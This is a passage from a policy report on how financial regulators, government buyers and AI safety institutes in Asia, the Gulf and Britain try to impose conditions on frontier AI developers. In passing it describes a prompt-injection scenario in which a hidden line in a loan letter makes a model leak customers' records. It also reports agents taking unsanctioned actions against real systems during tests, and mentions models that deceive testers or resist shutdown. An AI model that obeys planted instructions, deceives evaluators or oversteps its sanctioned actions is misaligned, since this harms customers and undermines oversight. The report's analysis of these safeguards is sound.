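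Even a test through the interface may need the developer's consent. The draft calls for red-teaming, especially of models that deal with customers or generate content. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards, so a bank that red-teams a model without permission may lose its account.

Singapore helps deployers run such tests. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency responsible for the digital industry, publishes a voluntary starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit covers problems such as invented answers, leaked data, undesirable content and manipulation through hostile prompts. It is meant for the finished application that the bank's customers use, including any filters and documents the bank has added to the model. For finance, Digital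 Policy Alert records that MAS published an AI risk management toolkit in March 2026, developed with a consortium of 24 financial firms and other organisations.

Better tools of this kind protect customers, but they also mean banks need to ask the developer for less. A regulator that wants safe lending should welcome this, but one that hopes to use banks to get information from OpenAI or Alibaba has less to gain.

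A bank also has no reason to ask for some of the information that governments want most. Flow-down can pass on only the concerns that arise from a bank's duties, which are mostly about its own customers and losses. A bank could satisfy its supervisor without asking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that has no bearing on whether the model assesses loans fairly. Cyber attacks are a partial exception because banks are targets, and in July 2026 MAS and the banks' association formed a taskforce on the risks that frontier models pose to banks.

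### The banks' objection

The banks told MAS that parts of its plan would not work with outside suppliers. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), which has about 150 member firms including banks, asset managers and law firms, responded to the consultation on 30 January 2026. Several of its requests make sense only if its members expect not to get information from large developers, although ASIFMA (2026) does not say outright that developers refuse to disclose it. It asks MAS to recognise that banks have limited knowledge of the training data of third-party models. It also reports that suppliers often change AI products without notice, which makes it hard for banks to assess the effects as MAS had proposed.

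The draft was more specific about contracts than press accounts of the final text are. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, MAS proposed that banks add clauses to their supplier agreements, such as audit rights and notification when a supplier introduces AI. If a vendor disclosed too little, the bank would carry out "compensatory testing". ASIFMA asked what would count as inadequate disclosure, and how the test would apply to commercial models, open-source models and online software.

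Much of ASIFMA's concern was about AI that banks' suppliers use in their own work. If a law firm or data company started using a chatbot, the draft seemed to make the bank responsible for that too. ASIFMA argued that such services "should not be – and likely cannot be" subject to the full set of controls, and that a bank should not have to meet them where the AI runs entirely in the supplier's environment. It wanted the duty to notify banks of changes to fall on general-purpose AI providers that contract directly with a bank, and gave ChatGPT as an example. On notification, the banks were therefore asking MAS to concentrate its demands on frontier developers.

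More broadly, the association proposed that providers remain accountable for whatever they control, and that each requirement fall on the party best placed to meet it. Banks could then rely on suppliers' attestations and certificates. This seems efficient, because a developer can test its model for dangerous behaviour once, whereas a hundred banks would each have to test it separately, with less access and less skill.

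MAS accepted several of the lesser points. Banks may use their existing committees instead of creating one for AI, basic policies are enough for low-impact uses, and banks get two years for the second phase, whereas MAS first proposed a single twelve-month transition period. It did not accept a transfer of responsibility, so banks remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. If a supplier's assurance is insufficient, the bank must make up for the shortfall or reconsider the service.

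MAS had a good reason to insist that banks remain responsible for the models they use. It does not license OpenAI or Anthropic, so if it moved responsibility to the developer, nobody answerable to MAS would bear it. Accountability also gives banks a reason to bargain with developers. If a bank could satisfy its supervisor by filing a developer's certificate, the developer would decide what the certificate covered. The Indian draft addresses this by requiring banks to validate models regardless of any certificate they hold.

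The banks' objection still has force where a single bank faces a very large supplier. A bank that cannot fulfil a duty may simply send a questionnaire, receive a link to a public web page, and record a human check as its compensating control, while the developer changes nothing. Banks could improve their chances by asking together, with one questionnaire and one standard contract clause, which would also make answering less work for the developer. ASIFMA notes that many parent companies develop AI tools and keep inventories centrally, so an international bank's head office can negotiate for branches in a dozen countries at once. But the larger contract reflects the bank's size more than Singapore's market.

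### Certificates and outside reviews in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates relies more on outsiders. Its central bank expects them to review AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. A reviewer hired by a bank cannot enter a developer's offices uninvited, so the review needs either the developer's co-operation or a report that the developer has already commissioned from its own auditors. Reviewers are much more likely to use an existing report, since large technology companies routinely obtain them for business customers, and the developer then only has to send the bank a copy.

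The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial law and financial regulator, requires certification for certain uses of systems that process personal data with some autonomy. Under Regulation 10 of its data protection rules, a firm may use such a system for high-risk processing only if the zone's data protection commissioner has set audit and certification requirements and the system meets them. Unlike the Singaporean and Indian texts, the regulation is binding law, and it has no provision for a firm to proceed with its own extra checks instead.

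Certification can give a supplier a commercial motive to co-operate, because it can sell a certified system to every firm in the zone, while competitors without a certificate cannot sell theirs for high-risk uses. But that supplier may be a software vendor that has built its product on someone else's model. The vendor could meet the requirements on consent, records and human oversight through its own part of the product, without asking the developer to change anything. The rules also apply only to personal data, so a certificate would not cover most of the dangers particular to frontier models.

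### India's advisory of March 2024

India had earlier tried a much blunter rule for the models themselves. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and the answer angered ministers. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to online platforms. Under it, anyone who wanted to offer an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model to Indian users had to get the government's explicit permission first and label the model's answers as possibly unreliable. The platforms had fifteen days to report on what they had done.

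Founders and investors in India and the United States protested that the rule would stifle small companies. Within days Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister responsible, said it was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. Lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the power to require permission through an advisory. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a new one, which dropped the requirements to obtain permission and file a report but kept the labelling requirement.

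The ministry had no equivalent of a banking licence. It had no procedure for granting permission, no definition of sufficient testing and no staff to examine models. Almost any general-purpose model could count as unreliable, so a strict reading could have cut off Indian firms from all of them, leaving no substitute. A developer that waited two weeks avoided the strictest demand without conceding anything. If India makes a similar threat again, developers will probably remember how this one ended and lower their estimate of *q*.

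During those two weeks, on 12 March, Google announced that Gemini would no longer answer certain questions about elections in India, which was about to vote. Google would probably have restricted these answers without the dispute, though the dispute may have influenced the timing. In December 2023, before the dispute began, it had announced similar restrictions for the 2024 American election, and it also applied them in other countries with elections that year.

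### Contracts that developers have yet to change

There is no comparable case, even a doubtful one, in the financial rules. ASIFMA names no developer that had offered its members new terms or documents because of the Singaporean draft, although such an example would have helped MAS and the banks agree on what was practical. The Indian draft names none either. It is too early to count this as evidence against flow-down, because the Singaporean expectations on third-party AI take effect only in the second phase and the Indian text was published for comment.

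When new clauses appear, it will be difficult to tell which regulator caused them. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to secure rights of access, inspection and audit from technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A developer that wants to supply European banks for such work has to draft these terms anyway. If it offers audit rights to a bank in Singapore in 2028, it may only be reusing a contract it wrote for European banks. Better evidence of Singapore's leverage would be a term that European banks had not already obtained, such as test results in Malay or Tamil, or notice of a model update early enough for banks in Singapore to repeat their tests.

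## Conditions in government purchasing

When a government buys AI for its own offices, the first premise holds almost by definition. The government can write its demands into a tender and sign only with a supplier that accepts them. But the supplier is often not the developer, and the contract may be worth too little for the developer to change anything.

### How a purchasing condition works

A labour ministry buying a chatbot to answer questions about unemployment benefits, for example, would first decide who may bid. It can require a security certificate or a local office, or exclude companies from certain countries. A company that doesn't meet these eligibility rules is rejected before anyone looks at its product.

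The ministry then specifies what the system must do, such as showing its sources or refusing to help with crimes. Some requirements are mandatory, while meeting others earns a bidder extra points. Extra points influence suppliers only when the competition is close.

The contract makes the winning bidder's promises binding. It can specify where the supplier stores data, whether anyone may train a model on the data, how soon the supplier must report a failure and whether officials may audit it. Like a bank, the ministry may want advance notice of model updates and the right to repeat its tests before citizens get the new version. If the new version fails, the ministry can keep using the old one for as long as the developer runs it, withhold payment or terminate the contract, and the threat of termination gives the supplier a reason to comply with all the other terms.

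Governments can set purchasing conditions without a new statute because procurement laws already let officials specify what they buy. A digital agency can therefore change the conditions for a whole government by circular. But a later circular can remove them, and the conditions bind only companies that want to sell to the state.

The developer may not be one of those companies. A ministry usually signs with a systems integrator or reseller, which rents the model through a cloud platform. If the ministry pays $10 million a year (an invented figure), most of it may go to the integrator for building and running the system, and perhaps $1 million to the developer. In the bargaining condition, the developer's *V* is the profit on that $1 million. The integrator has much more to lose, so it will work hard to satisfy the ministry, but it will prefer to do so without asking the developer for anything.

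### Japan's guideline

Japan sets out such conditions in detail in the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (*The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI*, 2026). A government council's executive board approved the current version on 12 June 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. The guideline is addressed to civil servants and does not apply directly to suppliers, so officials have to secure suppliers' compliance through tenders, contracts and supervision. It does not cover systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information.

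Officials first rate the risk of a planned system. They fill in a short form on whether a mistake could do serious harm, who will use the system, and whether an official will check its output. A program that answers e-mails without a human check counts as high-risk. Each ministry's chief AI officer reports projects that are probably high-risk to an advisory board. Japan's AI Safety Institute takes part in the board's work. The board advises, but the chief AI officer makes the final decision on the risk level.

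For the tender, officials use a check sheet of 33 requirements. Twenty are normally mandatory, seven apply only in certain cases, such as when the public will use the system, and six earn extra points. The company that builds the system could meet many of them without the developer's help:

| Requirement | What the supplier might show | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the model and its version | A list of the models in use | The system's builder |
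| Limit harmful output, such as help with terrorism | How the system refuses test requests | The builder with a filter, or the developer through training |
| Make it easy to change supplier | A design in which the model can be replaced | The system's builder |
| Reduce the risks of major model updates | How it tests a new version | The builder, if the developer gives notice |
| Make development open to verification | Technical descriptions of the model and its data | Mainly the developer |

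The Japanese requirement on harmful output covers a danger that a bank has little reason to ask about. Its suggested tests include requests for information useful in cyber attacks or in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a condition is fairly unusual. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. But a filter on the ministry's own chatbot would satisfy the requirement, and a terrorist would be unlikely to use that chatbot.

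Officials are to obtain information about the model, its architecture and its performance, but need only make reasonable efforts to obtain information about its training data and methods. If a supplier can't guarantee a given accuracy because the result depends partly on the underlying model, the contract check sheet recommends that the ministry contract for technical help with improvements instead. The Digital Agency also lets officials drop or relax requirements to suit a project's risk and stage, so a developer can't assume that every ministry will impose them all.

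Before release, officials run test scenarios to see whether the system is stable, meets the specification and avoids biased or improper answers. The guideline suggests adding red-teaming and independent testers. After a major model update or extensive further training, officials must recheck quality, bias, security and cost before users get the new version, though they may take into account the system's purpose and the expense of testing. This gives the ministry a practical reason to demand notice of such changes in the contract.

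If a serious problem occurs, such as a false answer that harms a citizen, the chief AI officer reports it to the advisory board when it happens and again after dealing with it. The guideline asks officials to consider contract terms that would let them obtain the supplier's data and audit it after such a problem. In September 2025, about 90 percent of government agencies were using generative AI without any reported risk incidents, according to MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027*. The lack of reports may mean that the systems were safe, or that staff did not recognise or report problems.

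The firmest condition is that officials may not, as a rule, enter confidential information into a service that anyone can use by accepting standard terms. For confidential work, they should normally choose a cloud service from ISMAP, a government list of security-assessed providers. A developer that offers only standard terms therefore loses this business. But a developer need not apply for the list itself if a cloud company registers its AI platform and runs the developer's model there under the cloud company's security controls.

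OpenAI nevertheless said it was seeking ISMAP registration when it announced a partnership with Japan's Digital Agency in October 2025. Registration would let it sell directly to ministries and keep the share of the price that would otherwise go to the cloud company. This is some evidence that a government market can get a developer to accept a local audit, though Japan's economy is much larger than Singapore's or the Emirates'.

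### Questions for the agency in New South Wales

New South Wales, an Australian state, puts its questions about AI to the agency that wants to use it. The NSW Government says its AI Assessment Framework is mandatory for all state government uses of AI, and that a new version also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The state designed it to fit Australia's national framework and the EU's AI Act, according to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*. Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, reports that the highest-risk systems are to receive independent oversight.

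The framework includes questions about whether a system can be shut down and whether it deceives. An agency can usually answer the first question itself by switching off its application and seeing whether the work can continue. Japan's check sheet has a related requirement for systems that must be very reliable, and lists an immediate switch to another model as one way to meet it. Deception is harder to assess because a model may give honest answers in an agency's tests and misleading ones in situations the agency did not try. To answer the second question well, the agency needs evidence from the developer or specialist testers.

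An agency that cannot get such evidence can decide not to buy, but the assessment has to reach the people who negotiate the contract. Under the original framework, the assessment often ran separately from procurement. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found that separate reviews of privacy, cybersecurity and procurement duplicated work and slowed projects. Separate reviews could also weaken the state's bargaining position, since a purchasing team might agree the terms before anyone had asked about deception. Japan avoids this by putting its requirements into the tender.

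### What Singapore, India and the Gulf states ask for

The terms Singapore has sought for its officials mostly concern data. When civil servants began testing Pair, a writing assistant, in 2023, the government arranged with Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's model through its cloud, to keep official information confidential. GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, has since developed its own tests and filters for AI applications. Like the testing kits for banks, these protect users and reduce what the state needs from the developer.

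India's purchasing rules have focused more on who the supplier is. In 2020 the finance ministry required bidders from countries that share a land border with India, including China, to register with a government committee before bidding. It also stopped most public bodies from inviting foreign bids for contracts below 2 billion rupees, a little over $20 million. An American developer can still sell to an Indian ministry through a local partner, but the partner then signs the contract and takes on its obligations. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents, a ban that required no change to either product.

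Saudi Arabia has used purchasing as a threat more openly than any other state. In 2021 it announced that, from January 2024, government bodies would generally stop contracting with foreign companies whose regional headquarters were in another country. Hundreds of companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, have obtained licences for headquarters in the kingdom. The government also offered them thirty years of tax relief, so the threat alone does not explain their decisions. Still, they changed their corporate structure to keep access to Saudi contracts, which is more than most AI purchasing conditions have achieved. However, moving a headquarters does not change the product, and the contracts covered far more than AI.

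Agreements between governments and developers look different from purchasing contracts. Their published terms mostly concern investment and access:

- **United Arab Emirates.** Under the Stargate UAE plan announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 builds a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Oracle operate. The Emirati side also agreed to invest in American infrastructure.
- **India.** In August 2025 OpenAI promised to distribute about 500,000 ChatGPT licences to teachers and students, working with the education ministry and other public bodies.

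Neither announcement included a requirement that OpenAI give the government test results, delay a release or alter a model. The contracts may contain more conditions, particularly on security. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement on security and the responsible use of AI, backed by the US and Emirati governments. The US government wanted assurances that China would not get access to American technology, and G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment. The United States was therefore the one that obtained conditions, and the Emirati buyer had to meet them. The Emirates accepted this because they wanted American chips and models so much, which left them little room to make demands of their own.

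### Cloud certification in India and South Korea

Cloud companies have dealt with purchasing conditions in mid-sized markets for longer than AI developers have. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology approves the cloud companies that public bodies may use. An approved company must serve them from data centres in India, keep their data there and pass a government audit. Microsoft and Amazon gained approval in 2017 and Google in 2020. All three had already opened Indian data centres, largely to serve private customers, so approval probably added only modest costs for audits, paperwork and some separation of government data.

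South Korea's Cloud Security Assurance Program, which began in 2016, required companies serving public bodies to keep those bodies' systems on machines physically separate from those used by other customers. Korean companies such as Naver and KT built separate facilities for this. Amazon, Microsoft and Google opened data centres in Korea for commercial customers but went without certification. They apparently thought the public contracts would not justify the cost of separate machines and changes to their standard systems.

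In January 2023 the Korean government divided the programme into three tiers. For the lowest tier, which covers systems without personal data, it accepted separation by software but still required data to stay in Korea. Microsoft obtained a lowest-tier certificate in December 2024, and Google and Amazon followed within about four months.

Korea had therefore relaxed its rules before the American companies complied. American trade officials had criticised the old requirement for years. Korean cloud companies objected to the change because it would help their foreign rivals, but the government had a reason at home to make it, as it wanted public bodies to use more cloud software. American pressure probably contributed, but there is no good way to tell how much.

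These cases suggest that a purchasing condition works when a company can meet it with facilities it already has. Companies could meet the data location requirements in both countries this way, but not Korea's requirement for physical separation. Compliance was also divisible in both programmes, since an Indian or Korean certificate changes nothing for a customer in Brazil. The certificates cover the security of the cloud, not whether a model running on it gives dangerous advice.

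### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in the United States shows roughly the most a buyer can demand. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million and similar ones to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic did not allow its model, Claude, to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the department decided that its AI contracts should permit any lawful use, and in February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set Anthropic a deadline to drop both limits.

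Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Defense Department and some other agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which could force defence contractors to stop using Claude in their military work. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the same day. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, though it said the contract contained safeguards against the uses that worried Anthropic.

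Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California suspended the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate statute.

Losing the contract alone was a weak threat. At its ceiling, the contract was worth about $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annualised sales of some $14 billion in February. The designation was far more serious because it endangered sales to other customers. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars, but still kept its limits. No ministry in Singapore or Abu Dhabi has a comparable budget or a similar power to frighten a developer's other customers.

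The case is a poor guide to how developers respond to demands that are easier to accept. Permitting the two uses would have taken Anthropic little engineering, so the cost of complying, *C*, came almost entirely from compromising its principles and its reputation with staff and customers. A developer has no such reason to refuse a ministry that wants notice of updates. The Defense Department also had other suppliers, and a buyer with good substitutes can get the terms it wants from a competitor even if the developer that refused doesn't change.

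### Small contracts and cheap offers

Most public contracts for AI are small by a developer's standards. A government can strengthen its bargaining position by using one set of terms for every ministry, so that a developer that refuses them risks losing all of its contracts with that government. A public contract may also help the developer win other customers, since a hospital or bank may trust a product that a ministry has tested. A government can therefore realistically ask for documents or notice of updates, but the business at stake is unlikely to cover the cost of changing a product sold worldwide.

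Developers sometimes charge governments almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to American federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google asked for less than 50 cents. A developer gives up little current income if it loses a customer at these prices, but it hopes to earn more after the discount ends, when officials rely on the product and would find it hard to leave. A government therefore has the most bargaining power before the trial starts, while the developer still has to win those future sales. If the government waits until renewal to raise its conditions, its threat to leave will be much weaker.

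Japan's guideline identifies dependence on a single supplier as a risk and includes tender terms to limit it. Suppliers must design systems so that the ministry can switch to another supplier. They earn extra points if officials can export their chat histories and saved prompts, or choose among several models. Ministries might do better to make data export mandatory, since it requires little of suppliers and makes switching easier.

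Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a more ambitious remedy, in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others commit to buying from one another's suppliers. This would give those companies secure income and data from real use. The paper recommends starting with AI for industry and infrastructure, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as its price. The plan would put pressure on OpenAI only indirectly, since a ministry's threat to change supplier would become more believable if the plan produced good substitutes.

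### What trade rules allow

Trade law restricts some purchasing conditions, though less than it restricts ordinary regulation. The main treaty is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. Singapore, Japan and South Korea have joined it, while India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. For the contracts the agreement covers, members may not favour local suppliers over those of other members, or use technical specifications to create unnecessary obstacles to trade. They may require only the qualifications a supplier needs to carry out the contract.

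Requiring a chatbot to refuse certain requests, or its supplier to give notice of updates, should be compatible with these rules if the requirement applies to every bidder. The agreement prefers specifications based on performance, and both conditions concern the product the ministry is buying. Requiring the developer to also change what it sells in other countries would be much harder to defend, because the ministry does not need that change for its own contract.

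The agreement also generally bans "offsets", which are conditions meant to develop the local economy, such as local content or investment. Singapore could therefore hardly copy the Saudi headquarters rule for contracts that the agreement covers. Exceptions for national security, public safety and human health can allow stricter conditions in sensitive work.

In one respect, purchasing gives a state more freedom than regulation does. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Singapore and Japan, generally forbids members from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling software in their markets. This rule is in the agreement's electronic commerce chapter, which does not apply to government procurement. A ministry buying software may therefore ask for code that a regulator could not demand from every seller, though the developer can decline to bid.

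## Regulators that act on a safety institute's findings

A bank regulator can tell banks to stop using a model, but it seldom has the staff to find out what the model can do. A safety institute could provide that information. If the regulator acted on the institute's findings, the developer would risk losing a whole sector's business, instead of only having to answer questions from individual banks.

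### From a test to an order

Suppose an institute finds that a model often obeys instructions hidden in the documents it reads, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. If a bank in Singapore uses the model to read letters from loan applicants, an applicant could hide a line in a letter telling the model to reveal other customers' records. Several things must happen before this finding costs the developer any money.

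A safety institute can test a released model through a paid account, or download it if it is open, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. But to test a model before release, or with its safeguards switched off, it needs the developer's consent. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* recounts how Britain's AI Security Institute got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic was free to refuse the institute that access. Developers may also have a good reason to stop outside tests. In July 2026 the institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

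A finding must also stay accurate long enough for a regulator to act on it. The institute first tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. In May it tested a newer saved version of the same model, which completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the April version. The newer version also completed a second simulation that the April version had failed (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A regulator relying on the April result would have underestimated the model within weeks. It could also overestimate a risk if the developer fixes a flaw while the regulator is still drafting its order.

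Confidentiality can keep an institute's finding from the regulator altogether. An institute has good reason to tell the developer first and others later, or in less detail, because the developer will want to protect its trade secrets and publishing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers. Few governments have written rules on who else must be told. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected require anyone to share the results with a named authority.

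A regulator that receives the finding still has to fit it to its own rules. A cyber test measures whether a model can break into a simulated network, while British regulators ask whether a bank could keep its important services running through a "severe but plausible" disruption. A model's high score on the test is weak evidence that any particular bank would fail that standard. Findings about prompt injection (attacks that use hidden instructions) are easier to apply. The Reserve Bank of India has already told banks to guard against it, according to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), so an Indian supervisor could connect such a finding to an existing expectation. The supervisor would still have to decide which results are unacceptable, because most of the documents that call for safety tests set no pass mark.

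Finally, the regulator's order has to reduce the danger. If hidden instructions make a bank's chatbot leak data, the bank can stop the leak by switching the chatbot off, and the developer loses a sale. But an order to stop using the model would not stop criminals from attacking banks with it, and it may take away a tool that the banks were using to find their weaknesses before the criminals do.

### Institutes without powers

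Schwab and colleagues classify nine bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they study as dedicated AI regulators, and find that five of them have no enforcement powers. These five, in Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, are institutes that governments set up to test or study AI, so they are regulators only in a loose sense. In all, eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, including Singapore, South Korea and Japan, but only the European Union's AI Office can act on what it finds.

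The AI Office can make demands of developers or fine them directly. The other ten bodies have to persuade someone else to act, such as a bank regulator. An institute without such powers may get more access to models, because a developer that submits one risks an embarrassing report but no penalty. A regulator that starts punishing developers based on those reports would remove this advantage.

### Britain's response to Mythos

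Britain is the best place to look for regulators acting on a safety institute's findings, because it has a well-equipped institute and strong financial regulators, and both were examining the same model in April 2026.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

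The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It advised organisations in general to install security updates, control who has access and keep good logs, but made no public request of Anthropic.

The financial authorities reacted quickly. By 17 April Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had said Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made the institute's result public before finance officials met to discuss the model (City AM, *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*). On 22 April a resilience group that the Bank convenes with the industry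 said the sector was "prepared" (Bloomberg, *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, 2026).

Three weeks later, on 15 May, the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sounded less relaxed in a joint statement. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) gives the date. The authorities warned that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and that firms which had neglected basic security would become more exposed. In the text on the FCA's website, they tell boards to understand the risk and firms to repair weaknesses faster, check their suppliers and practise recovering from attacks. They demand nothing of developers, and they end with a note that the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations".

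The joint statement does not name the AI Security Institute, so by itself it is weak evidence that the regulators relied on the institute's work. Bailey's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), sent in July to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, is better evidence. It cites the institute's evaluation of another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as showing a step change in cyber capability, and says the institute joined a May meeting at which firms and authorities discussed how the sector should respond. The Bank's July report on financial stability also drew on the institute's tests, according to a summary by the banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026). Both documents repeat the institute's caution that success in a simulation does not prove that a model can break into a well-defended bank.

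The Bank of England used the findings to decide what banks should prepare for. Bailey wrote that frontier AI "raises the bar" for what counts as a severe but plausible scenario, which means that banks must be able to recover from worse attacks than before. He also encouraged them to defend themselves with the latest models they could get. An order to suspend those models would have worked against this advice. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that repairing many more software flaws at speed could itself cause errors and outages (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026*, 2026).

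Bailey said the Bank was talking directly to AI companies, and he thought some restriction on access to the most capable models was important. But Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos Preview, and the Bank had nothing to withhold from it if Anthropic decided to lift the restriction.

Britain's law on critical third parties does reach some suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company whose failure would endanger the financial system, and the financial regulators can then demand information from it and give it directions. The first designations took effect on 13 July, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They cover subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle that provide cloud and other technology services. OpenAI and Anthropic have not been designated. The regulators may oversee only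 the resilience of the services these companies provide to British finance. They could ask Google how its cloud would survive an attack, but the law would not let them decide what Google's models may help other people do. The same limit would apply if the Treasury designated OpenAI.

### Singapore and India

Singapore's authorities took up the same subject within weeks. By 27 April the Association of Banks in Singapore was sharing intelligence about frontier models with its members, according to Reuters' *Association of Banks in Singapore monitoring potential threats from frontier AI models* (2026). In early May the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) met the heads of major financial institutions. The Cyber Security Agency also wrote to the owners of critical computer systems, urging them to have their boards review the risk (Oh, 2026, *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*).

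The taskforce that MAS and the association announced on 28 July had been bringing its members together since May. According to MAS and ABS (2026), they come from the two bodies, the banks DBS, OCBC and UOB, the stock exchange and two companies that run shared payment and banking systems. The announcement names no AI developer or safety institute as a member. The taskforce will share experience of using AI for defence, try out new tools and write guidance for financial institutions. MAS and the association say it is needed because frontier models can find and exploit weaknesses quickly, but they cite no institute's test. Officials may well have read the British results, which are publicly available, but the plan would make as much sense based on news reports alone.

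India responded even faster and in more detail. In April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, discussed the threat from Mythos with bankers and officials from the central bank and the national cyber response team. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* (2026) connects the talks to the worldwide attention Mythos was getting, and reports that the authorities were still assessing the size of the risk. The Reserve Bank sent an advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats to banks on 27 April and another to payment companies on 1 June. In early May the securities regulator announced its own taskforce and issued a long advisory calling for regular security audits, according to Business Today's *Here's what DFS Secretary Nagaraju says about banks' preparedness* (2026).

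The Reserve Bank's advisories, as KPMG summarises them, cover attacks on banks and banks' own use of AI. To defend against attacks, banks should assume that an intruder is already inside, repair exposed systems faster and rehearse their response. When they use AI, they should give an AI agent no more access than its task needs and require approval before it takes certain actions. They should also assess the risks of AI services from outside suppliers, test and approve material changes to those services, and add their own controls where necessary. A bank might ask a developer for information to do this. KPMG's summary does not cite a safety institute's finding as a reason for any of this advice.

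The Indian advisory to banks came eighteen days before the British joint statement. Press coverage and Anthropic's own claims seem to have been enough for a regulator to tell banks to improve their defences, without an institute's finding. In Britain, the institute added a measured result and a clear account of its limits. These would matter much more if a regulator wanted to restrict a particular model, because the developer would contest the evidence.

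South Korea has a safety institute but, like Singapore and India, has given it no power to act. In February 2025 the country's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend downloads of its app, but it acted on its own concerns about personal data and not on any safety institute's tests. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank already gives licensed firms guidance on AI, but Schwab and colleagues list no Emirati body among those that evaluate AI. An Emirati regulator could still use reports from abroad. A published British finding about prompt injection also applies to the same version of the model in Abu Dhabi, though somebody would have to check whether it holds in Arabic.

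### A rule that suspends use

None of these responses turned a finding into an order against a model. A hypothetical MAS rule that did so would apply when a recognised institute publishes a test in which a model reveals confidential data in more than 5 percent of prompt injection attempts. Banks would then have to stop letting that model read outsiders' documents wherever it can also access customer records. They could resume once the developer had supplied evidence of a fix and the institute had confirmed it in a new test.

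MAS already tells banks to consider suspending an AI service whose risks they cannot bring within acceptable limits. The main advantage of the hypothetical rule is that it would require them to suspend it. In the earlier example of twenty banks, the developer would not pay $10 million for a fix to protect $20 million a year, because it saw only a 30 percent chance that the banks would act, for an expected loss of $6 million. If an automatic rule raised that chance to 90 percent, the expected loss would be $18 million and the developer would pay for the fix. It would probably then sell the repaired model everywhere, since customers in other countries don't want their data stolen either. For the same reason, it might eventually have repaired the flaw without the rule.

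MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on guidance for AI agents, according to The Business Times. That consultation would be an obvious place to raise the idea, because agents that can both read e-mails and act on them are especially exposed to hidden instructions.

**False alarms.** Suppose the institute makes 200 attempts, so that 11 successes put a model over the limit. A model that really leaks in 3 percent of attempts is within the rule, but it can be unlucky in the test. The institute can reduce this risk by testing twice and publishing a failure only if both tests exceed the limit:

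| Model's true leak rate | Chance of suspension after one test | Chance of suspension if two tests must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent (should pass) | 4 percent | 0.2 percent |
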